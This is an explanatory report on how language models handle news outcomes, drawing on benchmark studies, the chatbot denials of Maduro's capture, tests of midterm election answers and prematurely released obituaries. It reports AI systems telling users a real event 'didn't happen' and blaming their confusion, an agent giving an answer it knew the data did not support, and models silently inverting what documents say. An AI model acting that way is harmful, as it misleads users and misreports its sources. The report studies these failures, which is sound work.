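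Models that carry out tasks also tend to act when they should hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the model should act in one version and hold back in the other. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% and 43.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back, with 79.0% against 76.5%, so the bias is not inevitable.

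Searching for more documents does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. But a summarizer can avoid guessing more easily than a chatbot that must answer a direct question, because it can leave the outcome out. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know", expresses great uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. A summary of a preview can be correct without doing any of these, as in "Littler faces Van Gerwen in final". Failure rates on direct questions may therefore overstate how often a summarizer would invent a winner.

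### Whether the invented answer is the expected one

The most direct test would be to delete the score from match reports, but none of these studies did so. A researcher could then use pre-match betting odds to count how often the summaries named the favourite as the winner and how often the underdog. If the models guessed at random, they would name each about equally often. Most of the experiments above counted wrong answers without recording how likely each one seemed beforehand. The Arctic test could hardly have shown a bias towards the expected answer, because replacing the correct option may have removed that answer. *When Confidence Fails* describes the chosen answers as plausible, which does not mean they were the most likely ones.

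Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, come closest to measuring this, although their subject is biology. They gave AI agents single-cell datasets and 18 questions to answer from them. Then they removed the evidence from the data, for example by deleting the relevant gene or by making the compared groups equal. Before each run, they used a fixed statistic to confirm that the altered data no longer supported the answer.

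Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, so the expected answer was right about as often as the favourites in the earlier examples. When the evidence was removed, agents often noticed the change but kept their original answer. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. It noted that PECAM1 was not in the dataset and answered PECAM1 anyway.

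Zhang and Li also counted how many answers were correct with the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and reversed when the evidence was reversed. Only 41% met all three conditions. Hiding the genes' names made agents much more likely to follow reversed evidence, which suggests that they had been relying partly on stored knowledge about those genes instead of the data.

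This is good evidence that models can fill a gap with the expected answer, but the questions were multiple-choice, so the agents may have used the remaining data to rule out the wrong options. The agent in the PECAM1 run described its answer as "the only option left". A summarizer couldn't work out who won a final this way, because a preview doesn't rule out either player. Even if the agents did use elimination, their willingness to give an answer that they knew the data didn't support would still be a problem.

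In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found partly contrary evidence when they asked models about images without attaching them. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of a kind common in tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. An unnoticed upload failure could have the same effect in a real product.

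Asadi and colleagues also looked at what the models invented. They asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of nonexistent medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of skin, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common findings, but the model reported diseases far more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. If it had reported the most likely finding among people who photograph their skin, it would presumably have reported many harmless moles.

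One possible reason is that the model's expectations come from text. Medical writing about an image usually discusses a disease, so disease may be the most likely finding in text even where it isn't among patients. News has a similar slant because upsets get more coverage than routine wins. The model's prediction of how a match report continues could therefore differ from the bookmakers' odds, and the errors it makes when filling gaps would not always favour the expected outcome.

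The researchers found another reason to doubt that the models were simply choosing the most probable answer. GPT-5.1 did worse on test questions when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they let it answer as if it had one. They suspect the model uses a different process in each case, though a model told to guess may also just answer more cautiously.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes, on theoretical grounds, that frequent patterns in the training text act as shortcuts, leading a model to a common inference even where the prompt calls for a different one. This could explain the missing diagnoses as well as the genes, because it depends on what is frequent in text rather than what is likely in the world.

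There is little evidence from news itself. *CoRE* (2025) had models identify the outcomes of events in news stories and in simpler stories. Given the full text, the models scored 0.11 lower on the news stories. The paper attributes this partly to bias from the models' knowledge of past events and partly to the greater complexity of news stories. The first explanation is consistent with stored knowledge influencing how the models read the outcome.

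## When the source contradicts what the model expects

When a report contains the result, the summarizer only has to repeat it. The swapped-outcome test measures how often it repeats an unlikely result correctly. For darts matches, the test could work like this:

1. Collect reports of finished matches and the betting odds from before each one. Take half from matches that the favourite won and half from upsets.
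2. Write a second version of each report in which the winner and the loser change places.
3. Have the summarizer condense both versions in separate sessions, with the same instructions.
4. Note whether each summary names the winner given in its report, the other player or nobody.
5. Compare the errors on reports of favourites winning with the errors on reports of upsets.

The test includes real upsets because editing a report can leave odd wording in it. If every upset in the test were an edited report, the wording might cause the errors, rather than the unexpected result.

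*COVERAGE-TRACE* sets three conditions for changing a fact in a source. The edit must change the meaning, keep the same kind of fact in the same form, and leave a text that is grammatical and plausible in context. The text is plausible if the rest of the report fits the new result. The result itself can be unlikely, because testers need to include upsets. If a tester swaps the winner's and loser's names only in the first sentence, a later paragraph may still describe the new loser lifting the trophy. Likewise, a tester who changes a verdict from "guilty" to "not guilty" must also remove the prison sentence.

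The test should use matches played after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. Otherwise the model may have memorized the real result, and the test can't separate memory from expectation.

Here are four patterns that a test with 100 reports, and so 200 summaries, might produce. The numbers are invented.

| Report says the favourite won | Report says the underdog won | Likely explanation |
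|---|---|---|
| 98 right, 1 reversed, 1 without a winner | 98 right, 1 reversed, 1 without a winner | The summarizer follows the report |
| 98 right, 1 reversed, 1 without a winner | 70 right, 27 reversed, 3 without a winner | It leans towards the expected outcome |
| 84 right, 14 reversed, 2 without a winner | 84 right, 14 reversed, 2 without a winner | It misreads reports, whoever won |
| 98 right, 1 reversed, 1 without a winner | 70 right, 2 reversed, 28 without a winner | It leaves out surprising results |

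If favourites win 80% of matches, the summarizer that leans towards them will be right about 92% of the time in ordinary use, while the one that misreads reports will be right only 84% of the time. The biased summarizer would therefore have higher average accuracy.

A person or a simple program should do the counting, because a language model used as a grader could make the same mistake as the summarizer. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) warn in *Task Matters* that a model's stored knowledge can bias its grading when the correct answer depends on a document that contradicts that knowledge.

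### Earlier experiments with swapped names

The test is a form of *entity substitution*, in which researchers replace a name, date, place or number in a text with another. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues developed the method in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) to see whether models answer from a passage or from memory. One of their passages stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, and the model still answered Germany.

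They considered only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a "memorization ratio":

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that give the original name and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute. For the upsets in the table, the ratio is 28% for the summarizer that leans towards favourites and 14% for the one that misreads reports. A ratio above zero therefore doesn't prove that expectation caused the errors. Checking for that requires comparing the upsets with the reports of favourites winning.

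A model trained on general questions went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time. Much of this came from memorizing the training examples. For the model trained on general questions, the ratio was 29.5% on its own training passages but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in its training data. This is reassuring for news, because a recent result is also new to the model. However, the ratio rose with model size, and for the largest models it rose even on the new questions.

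On questions close to its training data, the model was also less likely to follow the passage when the substitute was an obscure person. Underdogs tend to be less famous than favourites, so a swapped-outcome test may partly measure the effect of fame. However, adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, applied the method to summaries. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, which state a person's nationality, and replaced the person's name with one from another country. In one, they changed the name of the sprinter Antoine Richard, "a former athlete from France", to Naoki Tsukahara. The summarizer, an early language model called BART, wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

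For Asian names, 27.1% of BART's summaries gave the nationality associated with the name instead of the one in the text. The rate was 13.1% for European names, 3.7% for African names and 2.8% for names from the Americas.

These errors closely followed the model's expectations. When Ladhak and colleagues had the underlying model predict people's nationalities from their names alone, the countries it predicted best tended to have the most errors in summaries (a rank correlation of about 0.8). Memory of particular people doesn't explain this, because names from outside Wikipedia gave a similar pattern, with error rates of 32% for Vietnam and 2% for France. This is the best evidence here that an expectation, not just a remembered fact, can replace what a source plainly states.

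Both summarizers in the study are old. PEGASUS made far fewer of these errors than BART, at 4.6% for Asian names, and copied about eight consecutive words from the source on average, compared with BART's two. *AdvSumm* (2025) reduced BART's errors for Asian nationalities with a different training method, although errors rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

Calling the finalists Player A and Player B to avoid setting up an expectation may remove the errors a tester wants to study while introducing new ones. *Moneyball with LLMs* (2025), which had models turn sports commentary into tables of statistics, found that the models over-counted more when players had anonymous labels. Swapping real names had little effect in cricket and more in basketball.

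### Tests on more recent models

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on recent models that is most like a swapped-outcome test. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. In one document of each pair, the study confirmed something that models accept, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun, and in the other it confirmed the opposite. The models had to summarize each document in one sentence.

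All 22 model versions summarized documents that contradicted them less faithfully, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose summaries were faithful for 99.0% of the documents that agreed with it and 66.7% of those that contradicted it. GPT-4o's rates were 99.1% and 78.6%.

Most of the summaries counted as unfaithful did not report an expected outcome as observed. Many of the documents made dangerous or bigoted claims, which Claude often refused to summarize, and a summary also counted as unfaithful if it only softened "confirmed" to "claims". The 248 pairs about facts and mathematics are more relevant. When these documents contradicted what the model expected, and it had no general instruction to be helpful, DeepSeek-V3 reported the opposite of the source without saying so in 8.5% of summaries, GPT-4o in 7.7% and Claude in 4.4%. Claude more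 often gave the document's claim and then corrected it, which lets the reader see both.

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the errors on facts and mathematics to the models' stored knowledge. When they removed safety examples from one model's training, it became more faithful to documents with unsafe claims but slightly less faithful to those on facts and mathematics.

Models may be fairly unlikely to misreport ordinary upsets. On contested questions, such as whether immigration lowers wages, the gap was within five points of zero for every model. A darts final with an 80% favourite is probably more like a contested question than a settled fact such as the Earth's orbit. The risk should be greater for results that look impossible. One of the false factual claims was that someone had proved that P equals NP, which would settle a famous open problem in computing. A report of such a proof could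 one day be true, and a model that "corrected" it from memory would then report the news incorrectly.

Larger models did worse again. The gap was 7.2 points for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points for the one with 70 billion. It is unclear whether this continues in the newest models, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 returned empty or unusable output in follow-up tests.

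Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and several smaller models with multiple-choice questions. They found out which answer a model gave consistently, then wrote passages that contradicted it. For example, if a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage could attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. Although the researchers told the models to ignore their own beliefs and use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its own answer.

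The conflict made little difference when models only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer. This finding and PEGASUS's low error rate suggest that a summarizer is safer if it stays close to the wording of the sentence that gives the result. In a related approach, *NTS-CoT* (2026), a system for building timelines from news articles, has the model first extract the elements of each event and then write the summary from both these elements and the article.

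### When models follow the document too readily

The opposite failure, in which a model accepts a source's error over its own correct answer, is often more common. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, giving them documents with either the correct answer or an altered one. When the model was right and the document was wrong, the model adopted the document's error between 31% (Claude Opus) and 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time. When the document was right and the model was wrong, the model kept its own answer only 4% to 7% of the time.

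The second case corresponds to a correct report of an upset, so these low rates count against the idea that models habitually override their sources. The results on the news questions also count against it. These questions came from Associated Press articles and asked for figures such as how many points the basketball player Paige Bueckers scored in a title game. The models were right 6% to 11% of the time without the article and 91% to 97% of the time with it. But a model has little reason to expect one particular score, so these questions tested whether models could read the article more than whether they would accept a surprising result.

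When Wu and colleagues added four other documents on similar subjects, Claude Opus followed the correct document less often, 78% of the time instead of 90%. Most of the additional errors matched neither that document nor the model's own earlier answer. A chatbot that searches for a result may face a similar mix, such as one report of an upset among several previews.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to the quality of the evidence. It contrasts Longpre and colleagues' experiment, in which models relied on memory when the text contained crude name swaps, with a later one in which models followed fluent contradictory documents 96% of the time. It also cites a study in which models given 50 to 100 passages relied on memory less than 3.6% of the time. A model should therefore be more likely to follow a well-written match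 report than a passage about a war with Taiwan, and more likely still to follow a result that every outlet has covered. A brief first alert about an upset offers neither a full report nor coverage from other outlets.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were less persuasive about facts that change regularly than about facts that never change. In news, the facts that change regularly include who holds a championship title or public office. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that contested questions cause almost no trouble. Neither experiment used match reports.

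### Astonishing news and hoaxes

In *ClashEval*, models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from their own. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for a particular use. GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the correct document, and to 45 mg when given a version altered to state that dose. When the document gave 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to answering 20 mg.

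Going back to 20 mg avoided a dangerous error, although 20 was also wrong. The same behaviour is harmful when the implausible document is correct. If a true report of an astonishing event and a hoax have the same wording, a model that sees only the text can't accept one and reject the other, so a model that rejects such hoaxes more reliably will also reject more true reports. This could contribute to errors such as some chatbots' denial of the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, although late evidence is another possible explanation.

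The model may still be right to doubt an implausible report, since many are hoaxes, jokes or mistakes. Wu and colleagues mention that Google's AI summaries told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found erroneous or satirical pages. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with something absurd, such as a person's name, the model usually kept the original answer, which they note could give some protection against misinformation. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) adds that forcing models to follow documents by suppressing their stored knowledge can make them accept claims uncritically.

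The objection is right that doubt can be justified. By Bayes' rule, believing that a very unlikely event happened requires strong evidence, and an anonymous post is much weaker evidence than the same words from an established news organization.

A summarizer can doubt a report without replacing its result. Suppose that six of ten astonishing reports are hoaxes. A summarizer that repeats them all as fact makes six false statements, and one that substitutes the expected outcome each time makes four. One that checks for other sources and then writes "One website reports that the underdog won; no other source has confirmed it" makes no false statements. Readers don't get a definite answer, but they learn that there is something to check. Substituting the expected result hides this from them and misrepresents the report, even when the report is a hoax.

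Zahraei and colleagues make the same distinction in their scoring. They count a summary as faithful if it gives the document's claim and adds a clearly separate note that the claim may be wrong, and as a "silent inversion" if it states the opposite of the claim with no sign of a change.

Models don't always add the note. In one large open model, a training stage that teaches models to prefer one answer over another raised silent inversions of unsafe claims from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Zahraei and colleagues also had seven models summarize 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, and only two of the 4,592 responses were silent inversions. The models mostly softened the claims instead. The researchers suggest that this is because informal posts are less assertive than the study reports they invented. If so, models may be more likely to silently reverse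 claims in a confidently written news report than false claims in an informal post.

Telling a model to be faithful can remove useful doubt. When the researchers instructed models to report only what the document stated and add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", most became more faithful. But Gemma-3 12B had often handled claims about social groups by repeating them and adding a separate note. The instruction ruled out the note, and the model's rate of faithful summaries on those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

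Asking a model to be more suspicious can also make its summaries less faithful. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to reason step by step before summarizing, it was faithful to only 42.4% of the documents whose claims it should have accepted. It recast many of them as satire, fiction or thought experiments.

A phone notification may be too short to explain that a result is in doubt, but it usually has room to name the source. "BBC: outsider wins darts title" is only five characters longer than the alert without the source.

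## When the evidence arrives late

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid on Caracas early on Saturday 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired magazine asked four AI systems why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also Perplexity, a search service built on language models. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. It blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and social media misinformation.

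Perplexity gave a similar answer, that "credible reporting or official records" did not support the question's premise and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* records that Claude and Google's Gemini did not make this mistake. Wired remarked that ChatGPT "did not course-correct", which suggests that at least one of the other systems also started with outdated information and then corrected itself.

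Two systems stated as fact that Maduro was still president, the expected outcome, although news organizations had already reported the opposite. Both denials would have been correct on almost any earlier morning.

### From the question to the answer

This can happen at several steps, starting with whether the software searches the web at all. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, explains that chatbots don't search for every question because live searches take time and computing power. An automatic router chooses based on the question's wording and context, and the companies don't disclose how it works. If the router skips the search, the model has only its stored knowledge, which ended in September 2024 in the version of ChatGPT that Wired used, some 15 months before the raid.

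A search looks in an index, a copy of web pages that the search company collected earlier and keeps updating. For a while after an event, the index contains plenty of articles about what led up to it and none about the event itself. The company probably updates its copies of large news sites quickly, but an old page from a small site can stay in the index for much longer.

The search engine then ranks the pages, and the model usually reads only a few near the top. An old page can outrank a new one because it matches the wording of the question better or because more sites link to it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, includes an extreme example. Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about bird flu by writing that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", using a BBC article from 2006 as its source.

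The model can write the wrong answer even when it has the right page. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

Finally, a service may store an answer and give it to the next person who asks the same question, because this is cheaper than writing a new one. If a chatbot had correctly written on Friday evening that Maduro was in power, a stored copy of that answer would have been false by Saturday morning. A summary that stays on a phone's lock screen can go out of date in the same way. "Luke Littler faces Michael van Gerwen in PDC World Championship final" was correct on Friday morning but out of date by Saturday. A service that reuses stored answers can also keep repeating an error after the rest of the system has been updated.

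When no report reaches the model, it may treat the silence as a sign that nothing happened. How much the silence is worth depends on the search. Let $d$ be the probability that a report would have reached the model if the event had happened, and assume that there would be no false reports otherwise. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds against the event by

$$\frac{1}{1-d}$$

For a thorough search of a fresh index, $d$ might be 0.99, and finding nothing would multiply the odds against the event by 100. If the system didn't search, $d$ is zero and the odds don't change.

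The user's question is evidence too. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 against a capture, and people are 50 times as likely to ask why it happened if it did as if it didn't. The question alone shortens the odds to about 2 to 1 against. A thorough search that found nothing would lengthen them to about 200 to 1, and a denial would be reasonable. Without a search, they stay at about 2 to 1, which is far too close to justify saying "That didn't happen". These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a system that hasn't searched can't use a lack of credible reporting as an argument.

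### Why two systems failed

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that something about the wording or context led the system to spend less computing power on the question, so the answer may have rested on old data. If the system flagged the question because the news was so surprising, then expectation affected the answer before the model began writing it, and the system would have put less effort into checking events that seemed less likely. Dwyer didn't say that surprise triggered the flag, though, and something else about the question could have.

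The Tow Center repeated Wired's question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center infers that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistent use of search. It argues that if the training cutoff were the cause, ChatGPT would have been out of date both times.

This is plausible, but one repeat isn't enough to settle it. By 5 January there were two more days of coverage to find. OpenAI may also have intervened, since Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired did and thought the company had already patched the problem. A Slashdot commenter also got a correct answer that afternoon. A slow index seems a less likely cause, because Claude and Gemini evidently found reports at about the same time, although they may not use the same index as ChatGPT. A better test would have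 been to send the question many times within an hour and record whether the system searched each time.

One anecdote favours the Tow Center's explanation. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, complains that ChatGPT was denying Maduro's capture. If the conversation took place that spring, the news had been in search indexes for months.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, and reminded readers that these systems are "likely to be stuck in the past". Marcus takes a similar view of language models without search. The Tow Center replies that the companies advertise web search as a remedy. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Perplexity promises content "sourced from the Web in real time". The Tow Center considers it "a product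 defect" if such a product doesn't search when someone asks a simple question about the news. Calling this failure expected shifts responsibility to users, who can't see the signals the router relies on.

The Tow Center has the better argument. The September 2024 cutoff explains why the model behind ChatGPT had no information about the January 2026 raid, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied the raid. Even without searching, ChatGPT could have answered that it had no information either way.

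The Tow Center is too generous in calling Perplexity's answer "technically accurate" on the basis of the words "as of late 2025". Those words apply only to the claim that Maduro was president, and the statement that no US invasion had led to his capture is undated.

### Old facts and denied events

Chatbots also repeat facts that used to be true. In late May 2025, journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, asked ChatGPT "Who is the Pope?", and it named Francis. He had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him on 8 May. Copilot and Gemini gave the same wrong answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS.

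The three systems seem to have gone wrong at different steps. For one of its claims about Francis, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's article on Yle, which has nothing to do with the papacy. The journalists' instruction to use Yle's reporting where possible may have misdirected the search. Copilot cited Wikipedia's article on Francis and gave the date of his death, but still called him the current pope. Gemini cited nothing and suggested looking on the NOS website.

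The question "Who is the Pope?" gives no hint that anything has changed, and an old answer to such a question is usually still right. If an office changes hands once in ten years on average, a year-old answer will be correct about nine times in ten. A system that never searches can therefore answer most of these questions correctly while missing every change.

Wired's question, by contrast, contained the news, so ChatGPT had to reject what the user had just written to deny the capture. This is closer to reporting an expected outcome against the evidence, and it can do more harm. Reading that Francis is pope only leaves someone out of date, but ChatGPT's denial may convince a person who has heard about the raid that they fell for a hoax. The Tow Center similarly warns that confident denials could persuade people that someone has manipulated them.

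Denials also happen with older news. In 2025, Yle and the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told RTP that this was "a misconception" and suggested science fiction films as a possible source of the confusion. The mission had begun a year earlier, so late evidence is at most part of the explanation.

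### Measuring answers about the news

*RealTime QA* (Kasai et al., 2022) tested models on new questions about current events every week. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could often update its answer when given new documents, but tended to return outdated answers when the documents didn't contain the information it needed. This result is now mainly of historical interest, though the Tow Center describes much the same behavior in 2026 when a system doesn't search.

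The EBU and BBC study is much larger. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from ones audiences had asked. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

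They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing sources and claims that the cited source didn't support. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. But all four had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

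So the 45% is not a rate of false news. Even the 20% includes altered quotations and other errors unrelated to timing. The EBU does call outdated information one of the most common problems it found, and the differences between questions fit this. 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Death tolls tend to rise for days after an earthquake, so articles from different days give different numbers. But 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator also had such a problem, and that question is hard for other reasons.

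The assistants refused only 0.5% of all the questions. EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which found that chatbots stopped declining questions about the news once they had web search. The share of questions left unanswered fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which models became more willing to answer once they had documents, even insufficient ones.

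The products have changed a lot since then, and they were already showing signs of improvement. Between the BBC's first round of tests in December 2024 and this one, the share of answers the BBC tested that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%.

### Chatbots before the 2026 midterms

More recent figures come from studies of the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. They mostly concern deadlines, rules and candidates, which change between elections.

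Of these studies, only *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports outdated answers separately. The researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voters' questions for each of ten states. Of the English answers, 6% were outdated, another 6% were wrong in some other way and 16% were incomplete. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied most on old information, with 20% of its English answers outdated. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave 4 November as election day. The researchers count this as an ordinary error rather than an outdated answer, but 4 November was election day in 2025, so the model may have been repeating the previous year's date.

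Their comparison of states suggests where old answers come from. In Arizona, voters whose signature on a mail ballot didn't match had five calendar days after the election to fix it. Under the previous rule they had five business days, and every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. Because nearly all the models made the same mistake, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the current rule was hard to find online. In Ohio, the models' accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the errors there came from the models themselves.

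They also found that only a third of the answers without citations were complete, compared with 71% of all English answers and 55% of all Spanish ones. A missing citation probably means that the model didn't search, so this supports the Tow Center's view that the decision to search matters. But the models may have skipped the search more often for certain questions, which could account for part of the gap. The overall error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide, because the researchers chose several of the states for their recent rule changes.

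The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services, including Google's AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers about voting contained outdated or false information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

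Anthropic responded that IFPG had sent some of its questions through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI criticized an experiment designed "to elicit a particular response". This criticism appears to refer to a separate test in which the broadcaster NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, so it doesn't address IFPG's figures.

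For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. Of these, 48% didn't say which congressional district the address was in, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but only because they usually named no district.

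One of the Post's examples looks like an expected outcome. Google's AI Mode wrote that Steny Hoyer, a long-serving member of Congress from Maryland, was facing a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. Sitting members usually run again, so AI Mode could have written what was expected, but it could also have relied on an old web page. The cause is clear in another case, where ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after copying the mistake from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated.

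Amazon told the Post it had identified the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. Google said its systems check claims against trusted data, and Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, didn't respond.

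An earlier test by Forum AI found a higher error rate. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave about elections contained at least one factual error. The rates in these studies aren't comparable, because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

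All of these studies count outdated or wrong answers, but none of them measures how many occur because the model reported what it expected. A model that gives last year's deadline may have found an old page and summarized it accurately. To separate the two causes, researchers could supply the current page with every question and count the outdated answers that remain. IFPG also planned to ask chatbots about winners and final results after the election, which would come closer to testing for false reports of an outcome.

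Chatbots do much better at rejecting false stories. The six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested refuted 91% of the misleading claims in their English questions. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots handled these questions surprisingly well.

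However, a system could do just as well on such questions by denying every surprising claim. A fair test would therefore mix surprising real events with equally surprising made-up ones from the same week and count the errors on each separately.

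## Prepared newspaper copy released before the event

Much of the prepared copy in newsrooms consists of obituaries. Readers want a full account of a famous person's life within minutes of the death, and nobody can research and write one that fast, so journalists write it ahead of time. McCarthy explains in *Apple's Steve Jobs Caught In Obituary Oops* that only minor changes are then needed on the day. The New York Times had more than 1,500 obituaries ready in 2020, according to its own article, which the Star Tribune also ran as *News site mistakenly runs dozens of VIP obituaries* (2020).

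Sports and comment desks write articles in advance because of printing deadlines. A big match can end shortly before the presses start, so an editor may prepare one article for a win and another for a defeat, then discard the wrong one. British papers call this kind of copy "set and hold".

An obituary released by accident is a slightly different error from the Littler alert. The expected outcome on any given day is that the person survives, even at 90, and whoever releases a stored obituary by mistake hasn't inferred the death from the odds. But the obituary is written as if someone had observed the death, and the damage it does depends on how journalists marked it and which facts they left out.

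### Bloomberg's obituary of Steve Jobs

On 27 August 2008, Bloomberg News updated its stored obituary of Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, and at 4:27 p.m. New York time the obituary went out on the wire service that carries Bloomberg's stories to financial firms and other clients. Business Standard's *Apple founder reads his own obit* (2008) describes the update as routine and reports that the story was visible for a few seconds. A reader sent a copy to the gossip site Gawker, which published it in full.

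Concern about Jobs's health may partly explain the timing. He had been treated for pancreatic cancer, and his thin appearance on stage that June had started rumours that he was ill again. Newsrooms presumably revise obituaries more often when the subject looks ill. If so, an accidental release is most likely when readers are most ready to believe it.

The copy of the obituary in iClarified's *Bloomberg Publishes Steve Job's Obituary* (2008) has the words "HOLD FOR RELEASE - DO NOT USE" twice in a row near the top. An editor who read this warning could have held the story, but the publishing system evidently treated it as ordinary text and sent it to clients with the rest of the obituary. The obituary also had an internal label, "testjobs", which readers couldn't see. Gawker, quoted in Talking Biz News' *Apple CEO Steve Jobs is not dead yet* (2008), pointed out that the label might have calmed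 them.

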